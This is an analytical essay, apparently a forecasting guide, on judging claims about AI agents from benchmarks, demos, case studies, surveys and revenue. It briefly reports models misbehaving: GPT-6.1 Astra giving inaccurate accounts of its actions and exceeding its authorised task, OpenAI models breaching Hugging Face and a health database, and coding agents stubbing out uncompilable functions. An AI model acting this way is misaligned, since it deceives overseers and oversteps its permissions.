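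Some figures are meaningless without the name of a test. InfoCity reports that Sol is seven times better than GPT-6 Astra at everyday tasks. If GPT-6 Astra can do even 15% of those tasks, Sol's success rate can't be seven times higher, because it would exceed 100%. The figure may instead describe cost or speed.

Demonstrations are even easier to select. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video shown at the September launch, in which the model formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. Given ten takes, an agent that succeeds at such a task one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten is almost certain to have one. A successful video therefore favors the more reliable agent by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which would raise a 30% estimate that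 the company has that agent to 32%. If the company had made only one attempt, live, and it had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and the estimate would have risen to 66%. Axios added that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

A company with hundreds of customers can nearly always find one who is pleased, so a customer's quotation deserves attention only if the customer names a problem they had and explains how they tested the product on it.

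Availability and price are harder to misrepresent. OpenAI put both GPT-6.2 models on sale at once to subscribers and outside developers, who could quickly find out if its claims were exaggerated. A restricted release is more ambiguous, because the company may fear misuse, lack computing capacity or have an unreliable product. Prices also help readers check some claims. Astra costs exactly four times as much as Sol for every kind of token, yet InfoCity reports that Sol was about five times cheaper on a programming benchmark where it scored almost as well. Sol must therefore have used about a fifth fewer tokens, if both models used the different kinds in the same proportions. But a low price doesn't show that an agent works well, and a company may sell at a loss to gain customers.

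| Part | What the vendor of a weaker product would probably publish | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Gains on other benchmarks | Low, unless the vendor reports the same tests every time |
| Demonstrations | A similar film, after more takes | Low, unless live or repeatable by outsiders |
| Customer quotations | Similar praise from other customers | Very low, unless it describes a specific test |
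| Availability | Narrower access or a later date | Moderate |
| Price | A lower price for the same work | Moderate for cost, low for quality |
| System card | Lower ratings for dangerous capabilities, with similar assurances about safety | Higher for unwelcome results |

### Statements that cost the vendor something

A company would seldom invent a statement that harms it, so such statements are usually strong evidence. Courts make a similar assumption when they admit second-hand evidence of what someone said against their own interest.

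In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic would probably have said this even if its managers were mistaken in thinking the measures adequate. OpenAI's pause delayed its own products, so it is better evidence of a real problem than Anthropic's statement is of adequate safety measures.

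A statement can harm one of a company's interests and serve another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating forced OpenAI to add safeguards and invited scrutiny, but it also advertised a very capable model. The rating is therefore stronger evidence that Astra is dangerous than that OpenAI has the danger under control.

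OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

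Suppose OpenAI would publicly shelve a finished model with a probability of 0.3 if tests had found a serious problem of this kind, and a probability of 0.02 if they had not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 15, which raises an earlier 30% estimate that the model had such a problem to 87%.

The 0.02 may be too low, because OpenAI had something to gain. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and accessed an Australian health database. After those summer incidents, OpenAI stood to benefit from a reputation for caution, and another incident might have hurt it more than a delay. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping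 Prior Release* (2026). If the model had been a commercial disappointment, safety would have been a more flattering reason to drop it. Raising the 0.02 to 0.1 to allow for these motives cuts the likelihood ratio to 3 and the estimate to 56%.

The announcement is fairly good evidence that GPT-6.1 had trouble staying within its instructions, and therefore that a newer agent can be less reliable than its predecessor. It is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careful than its competitors, since those competitors may have shelved models without announcing it. The release of GPT-6.2 fifty days later does not show that OpenAI fixed the problem. Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not name. To judge whether the problem was fixed, a forecaster would need to see GPT-6.2's results on the same two evaluations.

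Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that costly decisions deserve credit. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and not selling to companies based in China. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. An ulterior motive reduces the weight of a costly statement but doesn't remove it. The forecaster has to estimate how often a company with the same motive, but without the stated problem or principle, would have acted the same way.

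### Laboratories' measures of their own research

AI companies also publish self-reported figures on how much of their own research is done by agents. Each figure depends on a definition that headlines tend to leave out. Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic included the statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development work, a figure that Anthropic could equally present to investors as a success.

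| Measure | Definition | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Share of the work that Claude leads while people supervise | Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work |
| OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks lasting 2–4 hours (October 2026) | Success rate on real research tasks, grouped by length | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra rated "High" for AI self-improvement (November 2026) | In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI |
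| Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (November 2026) | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | METR, using data that Anthropic supplied |

None of these measures converts directly into another. For instance, if Claude leads a quarter of the work, research does not become a quarter faster, because supervision and the remaining tasks still take time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with work that people lead could increase that speedup, and time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

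The 26% is therefore compatible with Anthropic's report in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up in its research. Anthropic had mixed incentives in reporting this. The finding looks like a statement against interest, since the company was preparing to sell shares and investors like fast progress. But Amodei was also calling on the industry to slow down, and admitting that AI had doubled the company's research speed would have strengthened the case for outside control.

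METR's November assessment, described in the previous section, seems to contradict the finding, but it measured how quickly the models' abilities were growing, not how quickly research was done. According to AP, METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. It is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own raters, but it still depended on Anthropic for its data.

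### Agent washing

Agent washing means selling older software as an AI agent. The software might be a chatbot that follows a fixed menu, or a script that copies data between programs. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimated in June 2025 that of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents, only about 130 actually did. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 5,000, that is roughly 3–7% of them.

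If the true share was 5%, an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability that a randomly chosen vendor had a real agent to only about 7%. But Gartner did not name the 130 vendors, so nobody can check how strict its definition was, and it sells advice to companies nervous about choosing badly. The share is probably higher now, because better models have made it much easier to build a real agent since Gartner made its estimate. A buyer can test for agent washing by giving the product a task whose steps the vendor could not have planned in advance and seeing whether it chooses sensible steps.

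Some companies have passed off human work as automation. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. He had told them that the app's AI completed purchases by itself. Prosecutors allege that it completed practically none and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders.

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had made misleading statements about its voice agent for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders required human help. The case concerned what Presto told investors. Regulators may never notice when customers merely buy a disappointing product, so the absence of an enforcement case is little evidence that a vendor's claims are true.

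### Six questions for a case study

A customer case study describes how one organisation used a product and what it gained. Six questions help a reader judge what it adds:

1. What is the baseline? An agent may look fast beside a telephone queue and slow beside the web form that customers already had.
2. What is the denominator? A success rate depends on which requests the agent received, and a success story depends on how many projects the vendor could choose from.
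3. How much human labour is left? People may still check the agent's answers, take over difficult cases or repair its mistakes.
4. Who measured the result?
5. Who paid? The customer may have received a discount, own shares in the vendor or be hoping to impress its own investors.
6. What happened a year later?

The choice of denominator alone can greatly change a figure. Suppose an airline reports that its agent resolves 80% of requests, but the airline sends the agent only the simplest 400 of every 1,000 requests and gives the rest to clerks. The agent resolves 320, which is 32% of the total. If one in five of those 320 customers has to write again about the same problem, the figure falls to about 26%.

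### Porting Bun to Rust

Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and had grown tired of bugs caused by memory management mistakes, many of which another language, Rust, catches before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using tokens worth about $165,000 at list prices.

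Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. After finishing the translation, the agents fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, then worked through Bun's existing tests until all passed on six platforms.

The baseline is Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He wrote an earlier version of Bun by hand, so he is well placed to judge, but nobody tested the estimate. Even if it is three times too high, the agents replaced a year of one engineer's skilled work. Sumner also says he would not have attempted the rewrite without the agents, so they mainly made a new project feasible rather than saving three salaries.

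The case is limited evidence about other projects because we don't know how many similar attempts failed. Sumner expected the experiment to fail, and if it had, he might never have written about it. The task also suited agents unusually well, because few software projects begin with such a precise definition of success. The agents had a working program to copy, and its tests, which make more than a million separate checks, did not depend on the language of the code.

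One engineer, Sumner, supervised the agents, but he knew Bun best. He spent three hours with Claude planning how to translate common patterns, then watched the work for most of the 11 days. He changed the agents' instructions when they ran commands that interfered with one another's changes, and when they substituted empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile. A less expert supervisor might have noticed such problems later or missed them.

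Sumner, who measured the results, works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He discloses this in his first lines and says he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale. The $165,000 is what a customer would have paid, and Anthropic's real cost may have differed. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes tests, but here the maintainer who accepted the code worked for the company that made the agent.

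Outsiders can check some of the claims. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which confirmed that Anthropic was shipping the new version to its users. Retellings are less useful as confirmation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner at length but gives the number of compiler errors as about 1,600, a tenth of his figure.

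The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and Sumner's team fixed them all. He reports that the new version also fixes 128 old bugs and runs 2–5% faster. In a test of 2,000 repeated builds, its memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of this improvement came from Rust itself and from further work after the port. Prisma, a database company, gave a more useful quotation than most customers do. It said it had tested the new Bun against specific memory leaks and connection failures it had with the old version, and that the new one handled them.

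According to Willison, the Rust version had not yet appeared in a general release of Bun as of mid-July 2026, only in test builds and inside other products. The 19 regressions are therefore an early count, and the first anniversary is in May 2027. The case is strong evidence that agents can translate a large program when they have thorough tests and an expert supervisor, but much weaker evidence about software work where somebody must first decide what the program should do.

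### The enzyme announcement

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, later narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

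Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

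If Mestre's complaint is right and he found the system first, Claude's result was not new to science. But an agent that found the system independently would still have shown that it could do a specialist's work. The case would even have an advantage over most discoveries as evidence of capability, since specialists already knew that the system existed. The Irish Times quotes another scientist, Seth Shipman, as saying he had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years.

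If Claude had learned the answer from Mestre, little evidence of capability would remain, as with a contaminated benchmark. Anthropic would deny this whether or not it was true, but a false denial would be risky for a company about to sell shares to the public, so its denial is some evidence that Claude did not. Information could also have reached the model by other routes, such as a biotechnology company's 2023 patent application that covered some of the enzymes. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The application may not have mentioned the repeating pattern, which Anthropic regards as Claude's contribution. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic said earlier research had identified the enzyme.

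Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein, quoted by Scripps News, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. According to The Irish Times, the scientists gave the agents five examples of the enzymes but did not publish their exact prompts. The prompts and full logs would do more to settle the matter than further statements from either side.

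The remaining questions have poor answers so far. The baseline is Anthropic's statement that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. Nobody outside the company knows how many other searches it ran before this one produced something worth announcing. Anthropic paid for the work, measured the results and wrote the report, which had not been peer reviewed when the dispute began. Its scientists don't yet know what the system does, so a forecaster should check in September 2027 whether anyone has found out.

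Anthropic's announcement that Claude had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets was based on better measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Anthropic still decided which results to announce, but an outside laboratory can clearly establish whether a protein binds, which leaves much less room for argument about who did what.

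### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two, and left customers as satisfied as human agents did. It expected the assistant to improve profits by $40 million that year.

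The figure of 700 depends on an unstated baseline. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 of them would have had less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, the same conversations would have needed about 2,600 people. Klarna's staff may have handled several chats at once, or many of the assistant's conversations may have been very short. Both explanations are reasonable, but they lead to different forecasts of how many jobs a similar agent could replace elsewhere. The comparison also depends on which chats are counted, because the third that went to people were presumably harder.

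Klarna measured the results itself, and it had a reason to look efficient because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also benefited from gaining a famous customer.

In May 2025, 15 months after the announcement, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. His admission is more informative than the original claim because he had promoted the assistant himself. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and by late 2025 was saying that it did the work of more than 800 people. The original volumes may well have been accurate, but it was a mistake to infer from them that the service was good enough. A forecaster who waited a year before counting the case could still have made that mistake, because the admission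 came three months later. A case is therefore worth checking again after its first anniversary.

### A catalogue of published deployments

Individual case studies can mislead, and collecting thousands of them does not necessarily solve the problem. AIUseCaseHub's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) draws on a catalogue of 3,980 AI deployments with links to public sources. AIUseCaseHub classes only 29.7% of them as agents, using its own classifier rather than the vendors' descriptions, so most of the catalogue concerns other kinds of AI.

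The catalogue contains 1,107 claims of improvement expressed as percentages, and 69.7% of these are multiples of five. If every final digit were equally likely, only 20% would be. A simple calculation suggests that companies rounded about 62% of the figures or chose round numbers to begin with, and that the other 38% are multiples of five only as often as chance would predict. A company that measured 41.3% may reasonably print 40%, but a manager's guess also tends to be a round number, and the reader can't tell the two apart. AIUseCaseHub notes that vendors reported these claims and nobody audited them.

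The sizes of the claims show selection more clearly. The median claim is a 40% improvement, and only 65 of the 1,107 claims are below 10%. Small improvements are common in business, but few companies would write a case study about a 4% gain, and fewer still about a loss. The median therefore reflects what vendors consider worth publishing and would be a poor forecast for the next company that buys the product.

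AIUseCaseHub also reports that, of the 153 deployments first documented in 2023 that it could judge, 97% "still have live public evidence". This is weak evidence that AI projects rarely fail, because vendors seldom take down a success story when the customer stops using the product. Klarna's first announcement was still online after the company had changed its policy, so a check for live evidence would count that deployment as surviving.

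Projects that fail early usually don't appear in vendors' case studies. Suppose 1,000 companies try an AI system and 700 abandon it within a year. Vendors publish stories about 90 of the 300 that continue, and about three of the 700 before those companies give up. Of the 93 published deployments, 90 (97%) last beyond the first year, compared with 30% of all deployments.

The 153 also leave out deployments the site couldn't judge. Its charts show about 260 deployments from 2023. The survival rate would be about 57% if the other 107 had all ended, and about 98% if they had all continued. Neither figure includes failures that nobody published.

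The catalogue's evidence that adoption is speeding up has a similar flaw. Among organisations that later documented a second deployment, 16% of those that started in 2021 did so within 12 months, compared with 64% of those that started in 2024. Adoption may have accelerated, but the comparison leaves out every organisation that has not yet documented a second deployment. The 2021 group has had about five years to document one, so it includes many organisations that took three or four. Equally slow organisations from 2024 have not had time to appear, which raises that year's share. Dividing by all the organisations that started in each year would remove this distortion, though the figures would still cover only deployments that somebody chose to publicise.

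## Measuring deployment with surveys, statistics and usage data

Unlike vendors' case studies, surveys can reach companies that gave up on agents or never bought one. However, surveys published in 2026 give widely different figures for how many companies use agents. The highest figure in the table below, 65%, comes from CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), a press release from a company that sells a platform for managing agents. ChapsVision (2026), which also sells agent software, found that only 10% of large enterprises had autonomous agents in full production. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) describes a survey by the data-software company Confluent, and News Anyway describes one by the consultancy Deloitte. The Russian trade site Sostav covers a study by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company.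 The other two figures come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* and the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 500 senior executives at firms with over $100 million in revenue and 5,000 staff | Published 2026 | Firms that already use AI agents | 65% |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Published August 2026 | Firms that are scaling agents | 40% |
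| Confluent | 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries | Published June 2026 | Organisations running agents in production | 32% |
| US Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | 2026 | Firms that use any AI | 22% |
| Deloitte | 501 senior US business leaders in five industries | April–June 2026 | Organisations with several agents working together at scale | 15% |
| TCS | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries | Published 2026 | Organisations that let agents decide alone in several business functions | 10% |
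| ChapsVision | Large enterprises | Published June 2026 | Enterprises with autonomous agents in full production | 10% |

### Definitions, firm size and respondents

Deloitte's survey alone could produce most of this spread. In it, 42% of respondents said their organisations were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding them across functions, and 15% had reached scale. A journalist could fairly report that 15%, 58% or 100% of these organisations use agents, by counting the last group, the last two or all three. The 58% is close to CrewAI's 65%. The three groups add up to 100%, presumably because Deloitte questioned only organisations that had at least started. If a third of similar organisations have not started, only 10% of the total are at scale.

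Respondents also disagree about what an agent is. According to ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'*, three-quarters of the enterprise leaders in a study by the research firm Forrester said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them in their operations for anything beyond what Forrester calls "agentish" chatbots.

Counting companies that use agents gives a different measure of deployment from counting projects. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) and ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* describe the same survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Half of the organisations had agents in production for limited uses, and another 44% had adopted them broadly in some departments, for a total of 94%. Yet around half of their projects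 had not got beyond a proof of concept. Both findings can be true because a company with one agent in production counts as a user even if its other projects are still pilots.

CrewAI's survey figures are hard to reconcile. Only 65% of respondents use agents today, but 81% say that adoption is complete or expanding across their teams. At least 16% therefore reported adoption without using agents, possibly because they counted pilots or plans. No respondent reported zero benefit from agents, although 35% apparently did not use them. Every company surveyed also planned to expand its use of agents, so the sample probably contained few sceptics.

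Firm size explains much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 22% and the higher figures. Most firms are small, so large ones hardly affect the average. Suppose 1% of firms are large and together employ half of all workers, and that 65% of large firms and 10% of small ones use agents. Then about 11% of firms use agents, but 38% of workers are at a firm that does. Someone forecasting the effect on jobs needs the share of workers. The Census figure also covers every kind of AI, so the share of firms using agents can't be higher than 22% and is probably much lower. The Census survey's great advantage is that it repeats the same question. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months.

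Company size seems to matter less when a survey leaves out the smallest firms. The technology news site VentureBeat asked 157 companies with at least 100 employees about letting agents change live systems without human review. In the June 2026 results, reported in *The agent evaluation gap*, 70% of companies with 2,500 or more employees allowed this or were working towards it, compared with 64% of smaller ones. With so few respondents, the difference could easily be chance.

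The respondent's job made a bigger difference when VentureBeat asked again in July. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 88% of people with the final say on buying AI said their companies let agents make production changes or planned to, compared with 75% of all respondents whose companies had agents. These decision-makers were 44% of the whole sample. If they were also 44% of respondents at companies with agents, the figure for everyone else was about 65%. Decision-makers may be too optimistic about their own projects, or they may work at different kinds of companies.

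A sponsor's interests can push a figure down as well as up. CrewAI benefits if executives believe that their competitors already have agents. ChapsVision, Dynatrace and Confluent each reported a shortage of something they sell. ChapsVision found that most companies lack data connections and controls, Dynatrace found that companies can't see what their agents are doing, and Confluent found that bad data holds agents back. All of these findings may still be true.

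### How much companies say they let agents do

Surveys disagree just as much about autonomy. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. TCS's figure for agents that decide alone in several business functions was 10%.

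Both results can be right. The five kinds of AI include robotic process automation, which covers scripts that copy data from one program to another. Companies ran such scripts unattended long before they had agents. A company whose payroll script runs overnight would count towards the higher figure, but TCS would count it only if agents made decisions in more than one part of the business. The managers also described what they believed their teams' systems could do, which may differ from what the systems did.

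Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 59.5% of 200 leaders at large North American organisations say they already run agents autonomously in production. Caylent, which helps companies set up such systems, commissioned the survey. The 98% in the title includes everyone who would accept autonomous changes under some conditions, however strict. Only 23.5% said agents were broadly deployed in their engineering and operations.

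Dynatrace's respondents said that people verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions. This figure comes closer to measuring how much autonomy companies give agents, because it counts decisions instead of companies. But few executives could know it without checking their systems' records, and it counts a $5 refund the same as a $5,000 one.

### The Berkeley study of deployed agents

Executives may never have worked on the agents they describe. Pan and colleagues, led from the University of California, Berkeley, instead questioned people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 engineering teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, starting with large technology companies in their own professional network and then looking for other kinds of companies and uses. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in final pilots. The agents' work included processing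 insurance claims, searching chemical data and diagnosing software failures.

From July 28 to October 29, the researchers also ran a 47-question online survey, which they advertised at a Berkeley summit on agents, at a meetup for people with agents in production, in an online course and on social media. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilots. Some of the other 220 responses may also have described systems that had reached users, because all the questions about the systems were optional and only 111 people said what stage their system had reached.

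Respondents could skip questions, so the best-known results come from even fewer systems. The ranges below are Wilson intervals, which account only for chance variation.

| Published result | Systems | What the survey asked | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 | How many steps or cycles can run before the system needs input from its user | 56% to 79% |
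| 74% rely mainly on human evaluation | 31 | Which methods give the team confidence in the quality of the output (tick all that apply) | 57% to 86% |
| 38% put technical performance, including reliability, first | 29 | Rank five areas by importance for further development | 23% to 56% |

The ranges don't account for recruitment bias. Engineers who attend a summit on agents are probably more skilled or enthusiastic than most, and companies can refuse to discuss an embarrassing system. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the bias and ask readers to treat the study as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

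The wording of the questions also makes the 68% and 74% figures weaker evidence. If an airline's agent looks up a booking, searches for flights and then asks the traveller to choose one, it has paused for user input after three steps, but nobody at the airline has checked anything. The 68% therefore partly measures how often agents talk to their users. The 74% is the share of teams that ticked at least one human evaluation method, so it doesn't show that they relied mainly on people. Teams also used automated methods, with 52% using a model as a judge and 42% using rule-based checks. The human methods listed included having people attack the system to find its weaknesses, which a team might do only occasionally.

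The interviews are better evidence about autonomy, because the teams explained their choices. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Only one let an agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system. These companies put agents into production by giving them smaller and safer jobs, so their success doesn't show that agents had become dependable in general.

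When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the survey results, agents ran for more steps without user input. The researchers conclude that teams tighten control as they approach deployment. Companies may also be more likely to deploy prototypes tightly controlled from the start. The study can't show which practices make a deployment succeed, because the main analysis leaves out abandoned projects. If the teams that gave up had also limited their agents to ten steps, the limit would not explain why the others succeeded.

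Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* reports a more recent survey of 400 data and technology executives, conducted in July and August 2026. AI agents were the main way of evaluating other agents' findings for 29% of respondents, and 53% expected this to be true in two years. The question differs from Berkeley's and covers only data analysis, but the answers suggest that most companies had not yet handed the checking to AI.

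### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat asks whether a company would let an agent change code or systems in production based on automated test results alone, without human review. Among respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the size of the July sample.

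| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Already allow it (all respondents) | 34% | Not given | 27% |
| Working towards it within a year (all respondents) | 33% | Not given | 20% |
| Rule it out for now (all respondents) | 22% | Not given | 35% |
| Allow it or plan to (companies with agents) | 66–75% | 75% | 56% |

The June figure in the last row is an estimate. VentureBeat published 66% for all respondents, and about 12% neither planned such changes nor ruled them out. If none of that 12% had agents, the figure for companies with agents was 75%, the same as in July.

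Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall. About 118 of the August respondents were at companies with agents. If the proportion was the same in July, about 91 of the July respondents were too. With samples of these sizes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points.

The mix of jobs doesn't explain the fall either. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. They are more willing than others to remove human review, so this change should have raised the August figure. With the same mix in both months, the fall would have been about 20 points.

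The respondents may still have differed in other ways. The two samples were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Plumb also reports that use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys. Companies rarely change their testing software that quickly, so VentureBeat probably reached a different set of companies in August. If that change in respondents produced a 28-point rise in one answer, it could also explain much of the 19-point fall in another.

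The published figure also combines what companies do with what they plan. Between June and August, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes fell by seven points, with a margin of error of about ten, so it may not have changed. The share working towards allowing them fell by 13 points, with a similar margin. If companies did become more cautious, the change was mainly in their plans.

The survey doesn't show why. The well-publicised incidents of summer 2026 may have worried some companies. Failures at respondents' own companies are a less convincing explanation. In August, 61% of respondents at companies that test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed with customers, up from about half in July. But according to Renascence, companies that had such failures in July were moving faster than others towards removing human review.

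Suppose a fall this large has a probability of 0.5 if companies in general had become more cautious, and 0.2 if only the respondents had changed. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which would raise the probability that companies had become more cautious from, say, 30% to 52%. Surveying the same companies in a later wave would give much stronger evidence than surveying another new sample.

### Usage logs and revenue

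Developers' usage logs record what people did with an agent, including use that executives don't know about, so they don't depend on memory or executives' beliefs. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in their companies, and a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading business information to an AI app. The manager said that blocking access doesn't work, according to Help Net Security.

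A log covers only one developer's customers, and the developer decides which figures to publish. If customers switch from a competitor, the log shows growth even though total use hasn't changed. A few heavy users can also make up a large share of the activity. If 99 people run one session a day and one person runs 101, that person runs just over half of all sessions. A forecaster therefore needs the number of users as well as the number of sessions.

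Logs of approvals and interruptions, such as Anthropic's from Claude Code, are good evidence of how much autonomy users grant agents, but they don't show whether a user read an action before approving it. If a team clicks "approve" every time, its agent looks closely supervised in the log but may in practice be unsupervised.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. Much of the money AI companies earn depends on how many tokens their models process:

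revenue = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If customers give an agent 25% more tasks and each task takes 60% more tokens, revenue doubles at the same price per token. The extra tokens might mean that the agent is doing harder work, or that it keeps failing and trying again. A more efficient model can also reduce revenue by doing the same work with fewer tokens. Reports of "annualised" revenue usually multiply a recent month by 12, which assumes that customers will keep spending at that rate.

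Revenue can also rise before agents do much useful work. Many organisations in the Dynatrace survey were spending $2 million to $5 million a year on agents while about half of their projects were still proofs of concept.

### From activity to output

Even heavy use of AI doesn't show that a company produces more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

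At the top of that range, coding activity is 2.8 times its former level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release involves about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity may go into larger or better releases, and some into code that people still have to review and test or projects that nobody needed. The flat downloads suggest that users were not getting much better software, although people may take time to discover new programs. A forecast based only on coding activity would have greatly overestimated the effect on output.

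McKinsey's figures show a similar gap across companies. The share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of the agents, so an agent could save a company time for a year or more before anyone could see the difference in its accounts.

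Surveys that ask executives about results are easier to run but less reliable. In the survey Snowflake published, 48% of agents' findings led to actions that improved the business, up from 37% a year earlier. But only 24% of organisations could evaluate all the findings their agents produced, so for most of the others the 48% must be partly a guess.

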